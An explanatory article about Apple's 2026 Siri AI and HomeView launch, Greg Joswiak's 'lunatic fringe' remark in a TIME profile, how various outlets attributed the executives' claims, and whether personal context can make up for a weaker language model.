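# Apple's "everyday people" pitch for Siri AI and Greg Joswiak's "lunatic fringe" remark

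## What Apple launched and what its executives said

Apple offers artificial intelligence (AI) mostly as a part of its devices. Since June 2024 it has marketed these features as Apple Intelligence, and the best known of them is the voice assistant Siri. In October 2026 Apple brought a rebuilt Siri to a new range of home products. Two days later TIME magazine published a profile in which Apple executives said they were not worried about trailing the leading AI developers because they were making AI for ordinary people. Greg Joswiak, the company's marketing chief, referred to the other audience as Silicon Valley's "lunatic fringe".

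The phrase spread the same day, mostly through headlines, some of which attribute more to Apple than its executives can be shown to have said. Much of the argument about the pitch depends on who said what and whose wording it was.

### Siri AI and the two executives

The new assistant, Siri AI, runs on large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT uses the same technology. Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI on 8 June at its annual developer conference. It also presented a new generation of Apple Intelligence there, according to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026). Users got the assistant on 14 September, according to Apple's dated list of announcements.

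Siri AI does some things that any modern chatbot does. It answers general questions with current information from the web and handles follow-up questions. It can also take account of whatever is on the screen, so a user who gets a text about a potluck dinner can ask what to bring and then save a recipe to the Notes app. Apple says Siri AI stands out for its use of personal context, the company's term for information about the user that the assistant can draw on, such as messages, mail, photos and calendar entries. Apple gives modest examples, such as finding the restaurant that a friend recommended in a message or a hotel confirmation number in an old email.

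Siri AI uses a component that Apple calls the system orchestrator, which can search an index of the user's content and call on a set of actions inside apps. Both the index and the actions stay on the device. The language models run partly on the device and partly on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests. Apple promises that these servers do not store personal data or expose it to anyone, including Apple, and that outside experts can check this.

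Siri AI relies on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, as Herrera (2026) reported for Fortune in *Apple's new home devices are a bet on its upgraded Siri*. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Herrera that the old Siri passed queries it could not handle to ChatGPT or elsewhere, while the new one answers directly. Sag also thought that the general public, the audience Apple says Siri AI is for, was largely unaware of the upgrade.

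John Ternus succeeded Tim Cook as chief executive on 1 September 2026 after running hardware engineering, according to MacRumors' *Apple CEO John Ternus Featured on TIME Magazine Cover* (2026). *Apple CEO John Ternus Says Siri AI Is 'Not Designed to Be Your Friend'* (Blake, 2026) quotes an interview Ternus had already given that month, in which he said, "Siri AI is not designed to be your friend, right?" He added that it was an assistant and would resist attempts to form a relationship with it.

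Joswiak is senior vice president of worldwide marketing. Much of that work is positioning, which means deciding whom a product is for and what buyers should compare it with, so it makes sense to read his remarks with that in mind.

### The home launch of 13 October

On 13 October Apple announced HomeView, its first smart home display, a 7-inch touchscreen for playing music, making video calls, and controlling locks, lights and thermostats. *Apple Unveils HomeView* (Voorhees, 2026) describes two models, both priced at $299. One sits on a table or counter and has a domed speaker base, while the other hangs on a wall and lacks the base and its woofer. Pre-orders opened the same day in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India, and on 15 October in Singapore. HomeView went on sale on 13 November. Apple had first aimed to release it in spring 2025, according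 to MacRumors (2026).

The display recognises up to six people by their faces and switches to each person's own screen. In Apple's launch announcement, Joswiak called it "completely personal to each user" and emphasised the personal context that Siri AI takes from the iPhone.

HomeView supplies personal context only to people who also own an iPhone or iPad recent enough to run Apple Intelligence. For the iPhone, that means a 15 Pro or any model from the iPhone 16 onwards. Voorhees notes that messages and calendar entries appear only when the display recognises the user and the paired device is nearby and recently unlocked. Everyone else in the household gets general knowledge, conversation and better music suggestions, which are useful but also available from Apple's rivals for less money. The Straits Times' *Apple brings AI-powered Siri home with US$299 HomeView hub* (2026), a Reuters report,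 lists Amazon's Echo Show 8 at $199.99 and Google's Nest Hub at $99.99.

Several other products arrived with HomeView:

- a new Apple TV 4K, the box that connects a television to streaming services, also at $299 and more than double the price of its predecessor;
- the HomePod mini 2, a small speaker that will receive Siri AI through a later software update;
- accessories that Apple developed with LG and Schneider Electric, among them a video doorbell, a thermostat and a smart lock.

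The Apple TV and HomeView reached shops on the same day that pre-orders opened for the first of the accessories, as Pandey (2026) reported in *Apple's smart home revolution starts today with HomeView and Apple TV 4K*. Siri AI is still labeled "beta" on both devices.

Herrera saw the launch as a way to get Siri AI in front of more people while Apple "plays catch-up in AI". Apple released its Home app in 2016 and its first HomePod speaker in 2018, but Amazon and Google have outsold it with earlier and cheaper home hardware, and Siri's weakness held it back further. Paolo Pescatore of PP Foresight, one of the analysts Reuters asked about the launch, doubted that households would buy more devices because of AI alone.

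Apple does not sell HomeView in the European Union and told Reuters this is because EU regulations keep Siri AI unavailable there. That explanation is slightly too broad, since Apple said in June that Europeans would be able to use Siri AI on the Mac and Vision Pro, and that only the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch would go without it at first. But HomeView takes personal context from the iPhone and iPad, so a HomeView sold in the EU would lack its main selling point. Apple named no particular law in the June announcement and said it was looking for a path that protects users' privacy and security. In China, Siri AI is not available at all while Apple works through the regulatory requirements.

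### The TIME profile of 15 October

The "lunatic fringe" remark, which was not directly about any of this hardware, comes from Andrew R. Chow's TIME profile *John Ternus Is Engineering a New Era for Apple* (2026). The profile appeared online on 15 October as part of the magazine's Best Inventions issue, and Ternus was on the cover of the 26 October print edition. The featured invention was the iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone, and AI was a side topic. In the Polish magazine iMagazine's long account of the profile, *John Ternus na okładce magazynu TIME* (2026), the most striking line is Ternus's verdict that earlier folding phones felt "kind of cheap and crappy".

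The home launch and the profile came close together and carried the same message. On the Tuesday, Joswiak promoted a display by pointing to what Siri AI can learn from a person's iPhone. On the Thursday, Ternus cited the same ability as Siri AI's advantage over rival assistants.

*Here's to the Normal Ones*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, quotes the passage that caused the stir (Heer, 2026). In it, Chow writes that Ternus and other executives "aren't concerned". With a populist backlash against AI under way, they present Apple's version as a "modest but personalized and privacy-preserving form of AI", meant to be useful to ordinary people and not just to dazzle the "lunatic fringe". Chow puts only "lunatic fringe" in quotation marks and credits the phrase to Joswiak. "Modest" is Chow's word, and a marketing chief probably wouldn't choose it.

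Elsewhere in the interview, Joswiak called the intended audience "everyday people", according to MacRumors' *Greg Joswiak Says Apple Isn't Focused on Making AI for 'Lunatic Fringe'* (2026). By iMagazine's account, he added that Apple likes the AI enthusiasts well enough and is happy for them to use its products. Asked about OpenAI's plans to make hardware, he replied "We don't feel threatened", which Christoffel's *Apple SVP Greg Joswiak* (2026) quotes in its headline. His reason was that Apple designs its hardware, software and services together.

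Chow also asked Ternus about the Google models behind Siri AI. Ternus answered that Apple doesn't try to make every part of a product itself and puts its effort where it can make a real difference. He argued that even if other companies build superintelligence, AI that would exceed human ability in most or all intellectual work, people will still want to talk to it on Apple devices. But Chow thought Apple was exposed if superintelligence does transform industry and society, because the models it trains itself are well short of the best.

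The claims, with their owners and the form in which the wording has come down:

| Who | Claim | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Joswiak | Apple Intelligence is for "everyday people" and not for the "lunatic fringe" | Both phrases verbatim, in MacRumors |
| Joswiak | OpenAI's hardware plans do not threaten Apple | Verbatim, in Christoffel |
| Joswiak | Integration lets Apple offer a better experience than anyone else | Indirect speech, in iMagazine |
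| Ternus | Apple need not make every component itself | Indirect speech, in iMagazine |
| Ternus | Siri AI's advantage is that the user's whole life is on the phone | Indirect speech, in iMagazine |
| Ternus | People will want to reach even a rival's superintelligence on Apple devices | TIME's paraphrase, in Heer |
| Ternus and other executives | Apple is building a modest, personal and private AI that helps ordinary people | TIME's paraphrase, in Heer |
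| Chow | Apple trails the best models and could be left behind | Chow's own observation, in iMagazine |

Later coverage tended to be more specific. AppleInsider's *Joswiak* (2026) names Siri AI in its headline, and its summary says Apple Intelligence "isn't made to be like Claude, Grok", two rival chatbots that the TIME passage does not mention. Four days after the profile, Lovejoy (2026), in *Apple is right about the wild west of AI*, took "lunatic fringe" to mean the most ambitious figures in the AI race. That interpretation may be right, but Joswiak did not explain whom he meant.

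### The Tom's Guide headline

*Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT*, by Amanda Caswell in the consumer technology site Tom's Guide on 16 October, is the boldest summary of the pitch. Its headline attributes the claim to Apple. The subheading attributes to Ternus, the new chief executive, the view that Siri's biggest advantage "isn't intelligence, it's something else entirely". The article opens by saying that he is making this case in a new interview, which the date and content suggest is TIME's.

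No Apple executive appears to have said, in those words, that Siri does not need to beat ChatGPT. The headline and the opening lines that repeat the idea have no quotation marks. Neither Ternus nor Joswiak compares Siri with ChatGPT in the passage that Heer reproduces or in iMagazine's much fuller account. The sentence is the outlet's paraphrase and should not circulate as a quotation.

Caswell's paraphrase is partly fair. Ternus named an advantage of Siri AI, its access to what is on the phone, but that is a weaker claim than saying that a shortfall elsewhere does not matter. The remark about superintelligence comes closer to the paraphrase, since it describes a case where someone else builds the most capable AI in the world and Apple still does well. Together, the two remarks lead to roughly what Caswell wrote, but the paraphrase is still an inference, and it commits Apple to more than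 either remark does on its own.

### The pitch as four claims

The remarks amount to four claims. The wording of the claims below is a reconstruction, and Apple's executives are more committed to some than to others.

1. The audience is ordinary people. This is Joswiak's claim and the best documented of the four, with his own words on both sides of the contrast.
2. Personal context matters more than having the strongest model. Ternus said only that personal context is where Siri AI has the edge. The "more than" is what the Tom's Guide headline adds, and the pitch needs it, because an edge that a better model could outweigh would be no reason for Apple to be unconcerned.
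3. The model can come from a partner. Ternus defended this as a general principle about where Apple spends its effort, and the use of Gemini in Siri AI already puts it into practice.
4. People will reach any AI, including one far better than Apple's, through Apple devices. Ternus's argument here does not depend on Siri AI being any good. If the second claim turned out to be false and users preferred a rival's assistant, Apple could still hope to sell them the phone they use it on.

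## Who the "everyday people" and the "lunatic fringe" are

The rest of Apple's pitch depends on its claim about its audience. Apple loses very little by trailing the leading developers if its customers have little use for what the strongest models can do. Otherwise, "everyday people" is a euphemism for customers who are getting less than they could.

### The remark and its missing names

Most headlines repeated the insult without the friendlier words around it. According to iMagazine's Polish paraphrase, Joswiak said that Apple doesn't make products for the committed AI believers who are chasing superintelligence. He said Apple likes them and they may use its products, but they are not its target, because Apple wants to make AI better for ordinary people. InternetUA's *Apple пояснила, чому Siri AI не намагається стати ще одним ChatGPT* (2026) presents the remark about the target as a direct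 quote in Ukrainian, roughly "that's not our target".

Polish and Ukrainian each have one word for both "target" and "goal", so the translations leave it somewhat unclear whether Joswiak was ruling out a group of customers or ruling out superintelligence as an aim. The part about liking these people and letting them use the products suggests he meant customers.

Joswiak didn't name anyone in the "lunatic fringe," as iMagazine points out. The only firm clue to who he meant is that Chow's profile and Christoffel both place the fringe in Silicon Valley.

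Joswiak has dismissed the technology industry's enthusiasms before. In October 2022 he told The Wall Street Journal that he would never use the word "metaverse", which Mark Zuckerberg was promoting at the time, according to 9to5Mac's *greg joswiak Archives*. Apple still released a headset in 2024 and called its function "spatial computing". Joswiak's dislike of a group and its vocabulary is therefore weak evidence about what Apple will build.

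### Four possible fringes

The "lunatic fringe" could be the **companies pursuing superintelligence**. This is close to how Lovejoy understood the phrase, and it fits iMagazine's wording about people "chasing" superintelligence. But Joswiak was talking about whom Apple makes things for, and companies are not an audience. Chow also wrote of "dazzling" the fringe, which makes more sense for people watching the AI race than for those competing in it.

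These companies also aren't a fringe in size or influence. At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They may be wrong, but they lead the best-known company in the field, and they regard superintelligence as something to negotiate over now.

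Many **people who believe in superintelligence** do not build AI themselves. According to Gizmodo, the idea that AI would change everything, and perhaps kill everyone, was considered fringe even in Silicon Valley, and opinion shifted only after ChatGPT arrived in late 2022. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI belongs with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, whether the prediction is utopia or disaster.

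Their essay helps separate what people believe about superintelligence from what they need AI to do, two things the "lunatic fringe" remark encourages readers to link. A person can think the talk of superintelligence is overblown and still want the best model available for work, while someone who expects superintelligence within five years still has to find a hotel confirmation number in an old email.

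**Enthusiasts who compare models.** InternetUA says Apple isn't aiming at users who constantly compare models by benchmarks (standard tests), how much text a model can take in at once, or how well it reasons. That description appears to be the outlet's own interpretation, though it fits a marketing chief whose job is positioning products.

But comparing assistants has become ordinary consumer journalism. In July 2026, almost two months before Siri AI's release, *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions* (Grabham, 2026) compared the two assistants for Stuff, a gadget magazine that also reviews headphones and televisions. Its readers are keener on technology than most people, but a ten-question test is much less technical than a benchmark table.

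AppleInsider's wording doesn't put every user of tools such as Claude or Grok in the "lunatic fringe". It refers to the tools that the fringe "praise", and many people use a chatbot every day without praising it. If using one were enough to qualify, the fringe would include hundreds of millions of people.

The "lunatic fringe" is most likely a mixture of the believers and the comparers, meaning people in and around Silicon Valley who are excited by AI for its own sake. NDTV reported that Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, had complained in June about companies that seemed to pursue "AI for the sake of AI". Joswiak seems to be describing those companies' admirers, in ruder terms.

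### Roosevelt's phrase

In the 1870s, Americans used "lunatic fringe" to describe hair cropped to hang over the forehead. Theodore Roosevelt made the phrase famous in 1913, when he reviewed the Armory Show, the New York exhibition that introduced much of the American public to modern European art. He wrote that there is apt to be "a lunatic fringe among the votaries of any forward movement", and he placed the exhibition's lunatic fringe in the Cubist and Futurist rooms. In his autobiography, published the same year, he applied the phrase to the fanatics who attach themselves to reform movements.

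Roosevelt, himself a reformer, used the phrase for people who shared a cause and took it too far. That sense fits Joswiak's remark better than the looser modern sense of "cranks", because Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, was complaining about the excesses of an AI movement that Apple has joined. The precedent is somewhat awkward for him, though, because Roosevelt also applied the phrase to the Cubists, whose work later entered museums.

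### Who uses chatbots, and for what

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, up from about 700 million in July 2025. With that many users, most are almost certainly ordinary people.

They also use it for fairly ordinary things. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham, David Deming and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, used software to sort a large sample of conversations from consumer accounts by topic. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Nearly 80% of conversations involved practical guidance, looking for information, or writing. Tutoring and teaching made up about a tenth of messages, and computer programming only 4.2%. The researchers also classified users by first name. Among those they could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by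 July 2025, so the early male skew had gone.

The sample leaves out business accounts and people who use OpenAI's models through other companies' coding tools, so it understates professional use, probably by a lot. The omission matters little for the narrower question of who uses ChatGPT directly.

Survey results are more mixed. The Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, including 58% of those under 30 and about 18% of those who had not gone beyond high school. The Reuters Institute at Oxford surveyed six countries in June and July 2025 and found that 34% of people used a generative AI tool each week, up from 18% a year earlier. Looking things up had become the most common reason. Both surveys are more than a year old and the market has kept growing, so current use is probably higher.

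"Everyday people" therefore covers two groups that need different things from Apple. Many have hardly used a chatbot, and a good assistant built into the phone could be the first one they use regularly. Others already rely on ChatGPT for ordinary tasks and will judge Siri AI by what they are used to. The day after Apple showed the new assistant, Caswell (2026) argued in *Apple spent years rebuilding Siri* that ChatGPT and autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, had changed what people want from AI, and that Siri AI might be "too little too late". People outside Silicon Valley have these expectations too.

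### Three people who are hard to place

A parent who uses ChatGPT every day to plan meals, draft letters to the school and explain fractions to a ten-year-old is an everyday person by any sensible definition. Benchmarks mean nothing to this parent, but they would still notice if an assistant explained fractions badly. The nearest real example is the writer of TechRadar's *I finally got Siri AI on my iPhone*, who gave Siri AI five jobs that normally went to ChatGPT's voice mode and reported, "I wasn't expecting it to be this good". That is one person's trial, but it is good news for Apple. The writer regularly uses ChatGPT, so Siri AI had to compare well with it to win them over.

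A teacher who builds small programs with AI is harder to place in either group. The teacher might describe a vocabulary quiz or a seating planner in plain English and have the model write it. A few years ago, anyone making software would have been at least a hobbyist. Now it takes an evening and no knowledge of code, but it does require a model that programs well. According to InternetUA, TIME says the new Siri can't program at the level of OpenAI's specialised tools. Apple's assistant is therefore not the best tool for this teacher, who is an ordinary person with an ordinary classroom problem.

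The third is a developer who buys a Mac Studio, Apple's high-end desktop computer, to run AI models at home. This person belongs to the fringe on almost any reading, yet Apple markets to them. When it updated the Mac Studio in March 2025, Apple advertised that the machine could hold entirely in memory language models with more than 600 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The version with enough memory for that cost over $9,000.

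Heer made the same connection as a joke, hoping that Joswiak's remark would upset the lunatic fringe enough for refurbished Mac Studios to come back into stock, implying that AI enthusiasts have been buying them up. Apple doesn't break down Mac revenue by model or buyer, so outsiders can't tell how much these customers spend. Still, Apple has advertised to them directly, so "they may use our products" is a modest way to put it.

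All three people also have errands of the kind Siri AI is for:

| Person | A task that needs the phone's information | A task that needs a capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Finding the date of a school trip in an email | Explaining fractions patiently and correctly |
| Teacher | Checking what time a colleague proposed to meet | Building a vocabulary quiz |
| Developer | Retrieving a hotel confirmation number | Writing and testing software |

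Each person appears in both columns, and the difference lies between the columns. The division Joswiak drew works better for purposes than for persons.

David Pogue, a technology journalist, fits both groups. He put Siri AI through 125 tests in September, as an enthusiast might. *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026) then logged his requests from one busy day. He used Siri AI to settle an argument at dinner with friends about which three old women in Greek mythology shared an eyeball (the Graeae), and later to split a restaurant bill from a photograph, which anyone might want to do. Pogue concluded, "I've largely *stopped opening apps*".

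Apple's own writing in June was closer to this than Joswiak's remark in October. When Apple (2026) announced the new generation of Apple Intelligence, it promised to bring AI "into everyday experiences" and to simplify "the things users do every day". There, "everyday" described what people do. Joswiak applied it to the people themselves, which was catchier but less accurate.

Apple expects this division by purpose to shift over time. According to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026), Ternus has said that Apple wants Siri AI to offer agentic tools once it can be sure that users understand the risks. Today, mostly enthusiasts give multi-step tasks to agents, but if Apple ships the feature, it will presumably present it as an everyday one.

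### "The rest of us", "the crazy ones" and "everyday people"

Apple has sold computers to people who don't care about computers since 1984, when it introduced the Macintosh as "the computer for the rest of us". Apple said in its advertising that year that few people had used computers because few knew how. Most computers required typed commands, which the Macintosh replaced with pictures and a mouse. "The rest of us" meant people who didn't know those commands, and Apple didn't use a term like "lunatic fringe" for the people who did.

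Apple's 1997 "Think Different" campaign celebrated eccentrics. Its television advertisement opened with "Here's to the crazy ones" over footage of Albert Einstein, Martin Luther King and other famous figures, and ended by saying that the people crazy enough to think they can change the world are the ones who do. That is also a flattering description of how people at an AI company see themselves. The title of Heer's *Here's to the Normal Ones* reverses the advertisement's opening line.

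The reversal is less hypocritical than it looks. In 1997 Apple was close to bankruptcy and had a small share of the computer market, so its remaining customers were a kind of fringe, and it made sense to congratulate them. Apple has more than two billion devices in use in 2026, and a company that size can't sell mainly to misfits.

Apple returned to the older idea in June 2024 with its slogan for Apple Intelligence, "AI for the rest of us". Fortune (2024) likewise saw the launch as making AI comfortable for "normies". It praised the "elegant simplicity" of the announcements and quoted Steve Jobs on how hard it is to make things simple.

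But the parallel with 1984 is weaker than it sounds. Before the Macintosh, most people could not use a computer without learning commands. By the time Apple Intelligence appeared, anybody could already type a plain sentence into ChatGPT, and more than 100 million people did so every week. Another company had already given the "rest of us" a simple version. Joswiak's contrast in 2026 has the same weakness. He treats the leading chatbots as specialist equipment, but ease of use is a large part of why they spread.

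### Designing for people who will never compare models

Joswiak has a reasonable answer to this. To use a chatbot, people still have to think of opening it, work out what to ask and supply the background. In June, MacRumors (2026) reported that he doesn't want iPhone users to have to be "prompt experts", people skilled at wording requests to an AI. "We want to meet them where they're at," he said. In an earlier interview with EFTM, he described the goal as helping people "do more with the devices they already use". According to 9to5Mac, he would ideally like people not to need to know that a feature runs on AI.

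Designing for everyday people is close to a duty for a company that sells phones to a large part of the adult population. Most buyers will never read a comparison of models, and many will never change a setting, so a feature that works only for people who seek it out fails most of the customers who paid for it. The 9to5Mac writer agreed, adding that nobody outside Wall Street cares how many features are labeled "AI". But Apple has not always followed the principle Joswiak now gives as its own. The same writer thought its 2024 rollout had felt a bit like putting AI into things for the sake of its reputation.

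Surveys of phone buyers mostly support Joswiak. In a 2025 survey by CNET and YouGov, only 11% of American smartphone owners gave new AI features as a reason to upgrade, down from 18% the year before. Far more cited price (62%) and battery life (54%). About three in ten did not find AI on their phones helpful and did not want more of it.

SellCell, a site that compares trade-in prices, got a rather different answer when it surveyed iPhone users in late 2024. Nearly half called AI features very or somewhat important in choosing a phone. The difference in questions explains much of the gap, since people will more readily call something "somewhat important" than replace a working phone because of it. Of the respondents who had tried Apple Intelligence, 73% thought it added little or no value.

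OpenAI called the ChatGPT option that Apple had built into the old Siri "dramatically underperforming" and described Apple Intelligence as having "minimal usage", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT in Siri was ‘dramatically underperforming’*. As a disappointed partner, OpenAI is not neutral, but its complaint agrees with the surveys.

All this evidence concerns the features that came before Siri AI. People may not want much AI on their phones, or they may not have wanted the AI that phone makers were offering. App Store downloads support the second explanation. ChatGPT was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States in 2025, in the same period when owners were saying in surveys that AI gave them no reason to upgrade. They could download the AI they wanted for free on the phones they already had. So Joswiak has good reason not to expect AI to sell many iPhones by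 itself. The surveys offer much less support for the idea that ordinary people will settle for a weaker assistant.

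## Whether knowing the user can make up for a weaker model

According to iMagazine, John Ternus said Siri AI had the edge over its rivals because a user's whole life is on the phone. Craig Federighi had made much the same point in June, when Apple announced the new Apple Intelligence, saying that truly helpful AI had to be "grounded in personal context".

### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

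1. Everyday requests depend more on the user's own information than on hard reasoning.
2. Apple's devices hold that information, and Siri AI can use it.
3. So a less capable model with the information can serve ordinary users better than a more capable model without it.

Some technical evidence supports this conclusion. In 2022, researchers at Meta built Atlas, a language model with 11 billion parameters that searches a collection of documents before it answers. After training on only 64 examples, Atlas correctly answered about 42% of a standard set of questions that people had typed into Google. That was roughly three points better than a Google model about 50 times its size that answered without searching documents. Finding a hotel confirmation number is similar, because a model can't work out the number by reasoning if it doesn't have access to the email.

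The first premise is stronger than Apple needs. Suppose Siri AI handles 80% of requests about the user's own affairs and a rival without access to personal information handles none, but the rival does 10 percentage points better on everything else. Siri AI then does better overall if more than about one request in nine is personal. If the rival can also read the user's mail and handles 60% of personal requests, that threshold rises to one in three. These figures are invented, but they suggest that Apple should worry more about rivals getting access to users' information than about how often users need it.

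The calculation also assumes that people use only one assistant and that every request matters equally. But someone can ask Siri AI which restaurant a friend recommended and ask ChatGPT about a medicine, and a mistake about the medicine would be much more serious.

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of requests is personal. Most of the uses in the 2025 study of ChatGPT conversations don't require access to anyone's mailbox. But people use ChatGPT for what it does well, so few would have asked it what time a colleague had proposed to meet.

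The gap between Siri AI's model and stronger ones varies by task. InternetUA reports that TIME ranks it below Anthropic's Claude at handling text and below OpenAI's tools at programming. But in June Apple promised "frontier-level intelligence" from its servers, which implies performance close to that of the most capable models available.

Most of Joswiak's everyday people don't need help with coding, but writing is one of the main things they use chatbots for. Personal context helps Apple here, because Siri AI can imitate the way a user normally writes to a particular person. In Apple's example, someone who usually sends their manager short bullet points gets a draft in the same style. That may well be more useful than Claude's better prose for a two-line email, but most people would probably want the better prose for a complaint to a landlord or a letter of condolence.

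### How Siri AI handles one request

Apple has described the parts of Siri AI but not the exact order in which they work, so the sequence here is partly a reconstruction. A user might say, "Text Sam my flight number for Friday."

The phone first turns speech into text. Apple's most advanced on-device model makes dictation more accurate, but when Apple announced it in June, only the iPhone Air and the two 17 Pro models could run it. Dictation can mishear a name, such as Pam for Sam. A language model can correct many such errors from the rest of the sentence. *The New Siri AI*, a blog post from the summer's testing period, describes Apple's dictation as "a bit behind" but finds that the model understands most requests even when the transcript is wrong. A misheard name is harder to correct if the user knows both a Sam and a Pam.

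Next the language model has to work out that the user wants a search followed by a message. The request could be ambiguous if there are two Sams in the contacts or two flights on Friday. A capable model will notice the ambiguity and ask, whereas a weaker one is more likely to guess.

For the search, the system orchestrator uses its index of the user's content, which Apple calls the Spotlight index. Apple's standard example, finding a hotel confirmation number, involves nearly the same search. It can fail if the booking is in an app the index doesn't cover, because personal context includes other companies' apps only when their developers integrate them with Spotlight. In countries where people mostly message each other on WhatsApp, for instance, Siri AI's access to their conversations depends on whether Meta, WhatsApp's owner, integrates the app. Ternus's claim about a user's whole life is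 therefore somewhat overstated.

The search can also return the wrong email. Airlines change flights, so the mailbox may contain both an original booking and a later correction that match the request. If Siri AI picks the older email, Sam gets a plausible but outdated flight number, which would cause more trouble than an empty result.

If the airline's email is open, Siri AI may not need to search, because it can read the screen. "Send this to Sam" should be enough, although "this" might mean the flight number or the whole email.

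The orchestrator writes the message using the App Toolbox, its set of app actions. This step fails if Sam is only on a messaging service whose app offers no suitable action, or if the text goes to a group that includes Sam.

The language models may run on the phone or on Apple's servers, and Apple's June announcement doesn't specify which requests run where. A request that needs a server will fail without an internet connection. Apple also sets daily limits on some features that use its large server models, including image generation.

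Small error rates add up across the stages of a request. The request to text Sam has four: hearing, interpreting, searching and acting. If each works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the right message reaches Sam about 81% of the time. At 99% per stage, that rises to about 96%. Access to the user's information makes the search possible and can help with interpretation, for example by showing which Sam the user texts most often. It doesn't help Siri hear the request or act in an app that offers no actions, and interpretation still depends mostly on the model.

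One Apple feature, Call Context, avoids nearly all of these problems. When a user phones an airline, it can find the confirmation code in Mail and show it on the screen. Apple explains that the feature relies on whom the user is calling, not on what anyone says, and it runs entirely on the device. It therefore has no speech to misunderstand and very little to reason about. Call Context is the best example of information making up for a weaker model, partly because it does so little of what an assistant normally does.

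### What the hands-on tests measured

Reviewers who used Siri AI on a phone have mostly liked it, but few tested whether personal context makes up for a weaker model.

None of the ten questions that Grabham put to Siri AI and ChatGPT in July 2026 involved personal information. Grabham asked for a route from Times Square to Coney Island, a four-line poem about Wi-Fi in the style of a medieval bard, the winner of the 2034 World Cup (to see whether the assistants would make one up) and the answers to several riddles. Two of the riddles, about a bat and ball and about machines making widgets, come from a short test that the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. Their answers are widely available online, so they were probably in any modern model's training data.

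ChatGPT solved the bat-and-ball problem but gave the subway fare as $2.90, about six months after New York had raised it to $3. This slightly supports Apple's general idea, since ChatGPT needed newer information rather than better reasoning. But the current fare is public, so any assistant that searches the web can find it.

Grabham had expected the two assistants to give similar answers, even though they run on different models. He had run the same kind of test against Google's assistant in June and published it as *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and Google Gemini*. Questions like these can show that an assistant is bad, but they do little to distinguish between two competent ones.

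The five jobs in TechRadar's September trial had a different limitation. The reviewer, Graham Barlow, normally gave them to ChatGPT, so a chatbot could already do them without Siri AI's access to the phone. Siri AI had arrived on his iPhone only the day before. His favourable verdict is good evidence that Siri AI had become a decent chatbot, but it is very little evidence about personal context.

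*The New Siri AI* ranks the assistant's abilities in the opposite order to Apple's pitch: "strong at world knowledge, solid at personal context queries and competent at performing actions". The blogger had started asking Siri AI trivia questions because summoning it was quicker than opening the ChatGPT app. So part of Siri AI's appeal is the convenience of the phone's side button, which doesn't depend on what Siri AI knows about the user.

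Longer trials were also positive. Gizmodo (2026) published an enthusiastic account of just over a month of daily use on an iPhone Air during the testing period. However, the reviewer needed "maybe two weeks" to learn what Siri AI could and couldn't do, even though it is meant to spare people from becoming prompt experts. Bhutani (2026), in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, thought an early version was imperfect but "off to a solid start". TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* went further and credited Apple with understanding what most people want from AI.

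*Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most* (Singh, 2026) probably has the most informative comparison. Apple built Siri AI's models with Google, using Gemini, so comparing the two assistants comes closer than the other tests to keeping the model the same while changing what it can access. Singh, who lives in India, used Siri AI on an iPhone alongside Gemini on a Google Pixel phone.

Singh asked Gemini to add a task to TickTick, a to-do app, but Gemini put it in Google Tasks without checking first. Siri AI added and managed tasks in TickTick without Singh having to name the app each time. It could also add groceries to the basket in the Indian delivery app Blinkit, something Singh does several times a week. Gemini did better inside Google's own services, where it could edit spreadsheets on request and run multi-step research, and Singh wrote that it "rarely disappoints me".

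An assistant with better connections did beat one with a closely related model. But Singh's result concerns actions in apps more than personal information, and it depends on the country. In North America, Gemini works with services such as Instacart for groceries and Zillow for home tours, and Singh expected some readers there to have the opposite experience. Apple's team in India had worked closely with local developers to get their apps ready. Keeping that kind of advantage takes continuing work, which Google can also do.

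None of these trials is large enough to settle much. Suppose one assistant truly gets 90% of requests right and another gets 70%, a big difference in daily use. The worse assistant will still tie or win about 19% of the time in a ten-question test, and about a third of the time in a five-question test. With David Pogue's 125 tests, that result would be very unlikely, provided both assistants got the same tests.

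The tests would have other weaknesses even with more questions. Language models can answer the same question differently on a second try, so one success may be luck. The testers were technology writers who chose their own tasks, and several were using unfinished software. Personal context is particularly hard to test fairly, because nobody else can repeat a search of a reviewer's mailbox. A convincing test would need to put the same requests to every assistant, using a set of invented mailboxes that include changed bookings and people who share a first name.

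### Requests that need both information and reasoning

Suppose an airline cancels a user's Friday flight and emails three alternatives. The user has a family dinner that evening and wants to know which flight to take. Siri AI could in principle find the airline's email, the dinner in the calendar and a message from the user's sister saying the restaurant won't hold the table after eight.

The assistant then has the difficult job of allowing for the time difference and the journey from the airport, and judging whether a 40-minute connection is a reasonable risk. It may also have to check what the airline owes the passenger. A weak model with all the right facts might recommend a flight that lands at 7:40 without making these checks. A strong model without the facts could give sensible advice on how to choose a flight but couldn't pick one for the user.

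Missing personal context is easier to fix than weaker reasoning. The user can paste the airline's email and the time of the dinner into ChatGPT in under a minute, but has no way to improve Siri AI's reasoning. This is a serious problem for the claim that personal context matters more than the model.

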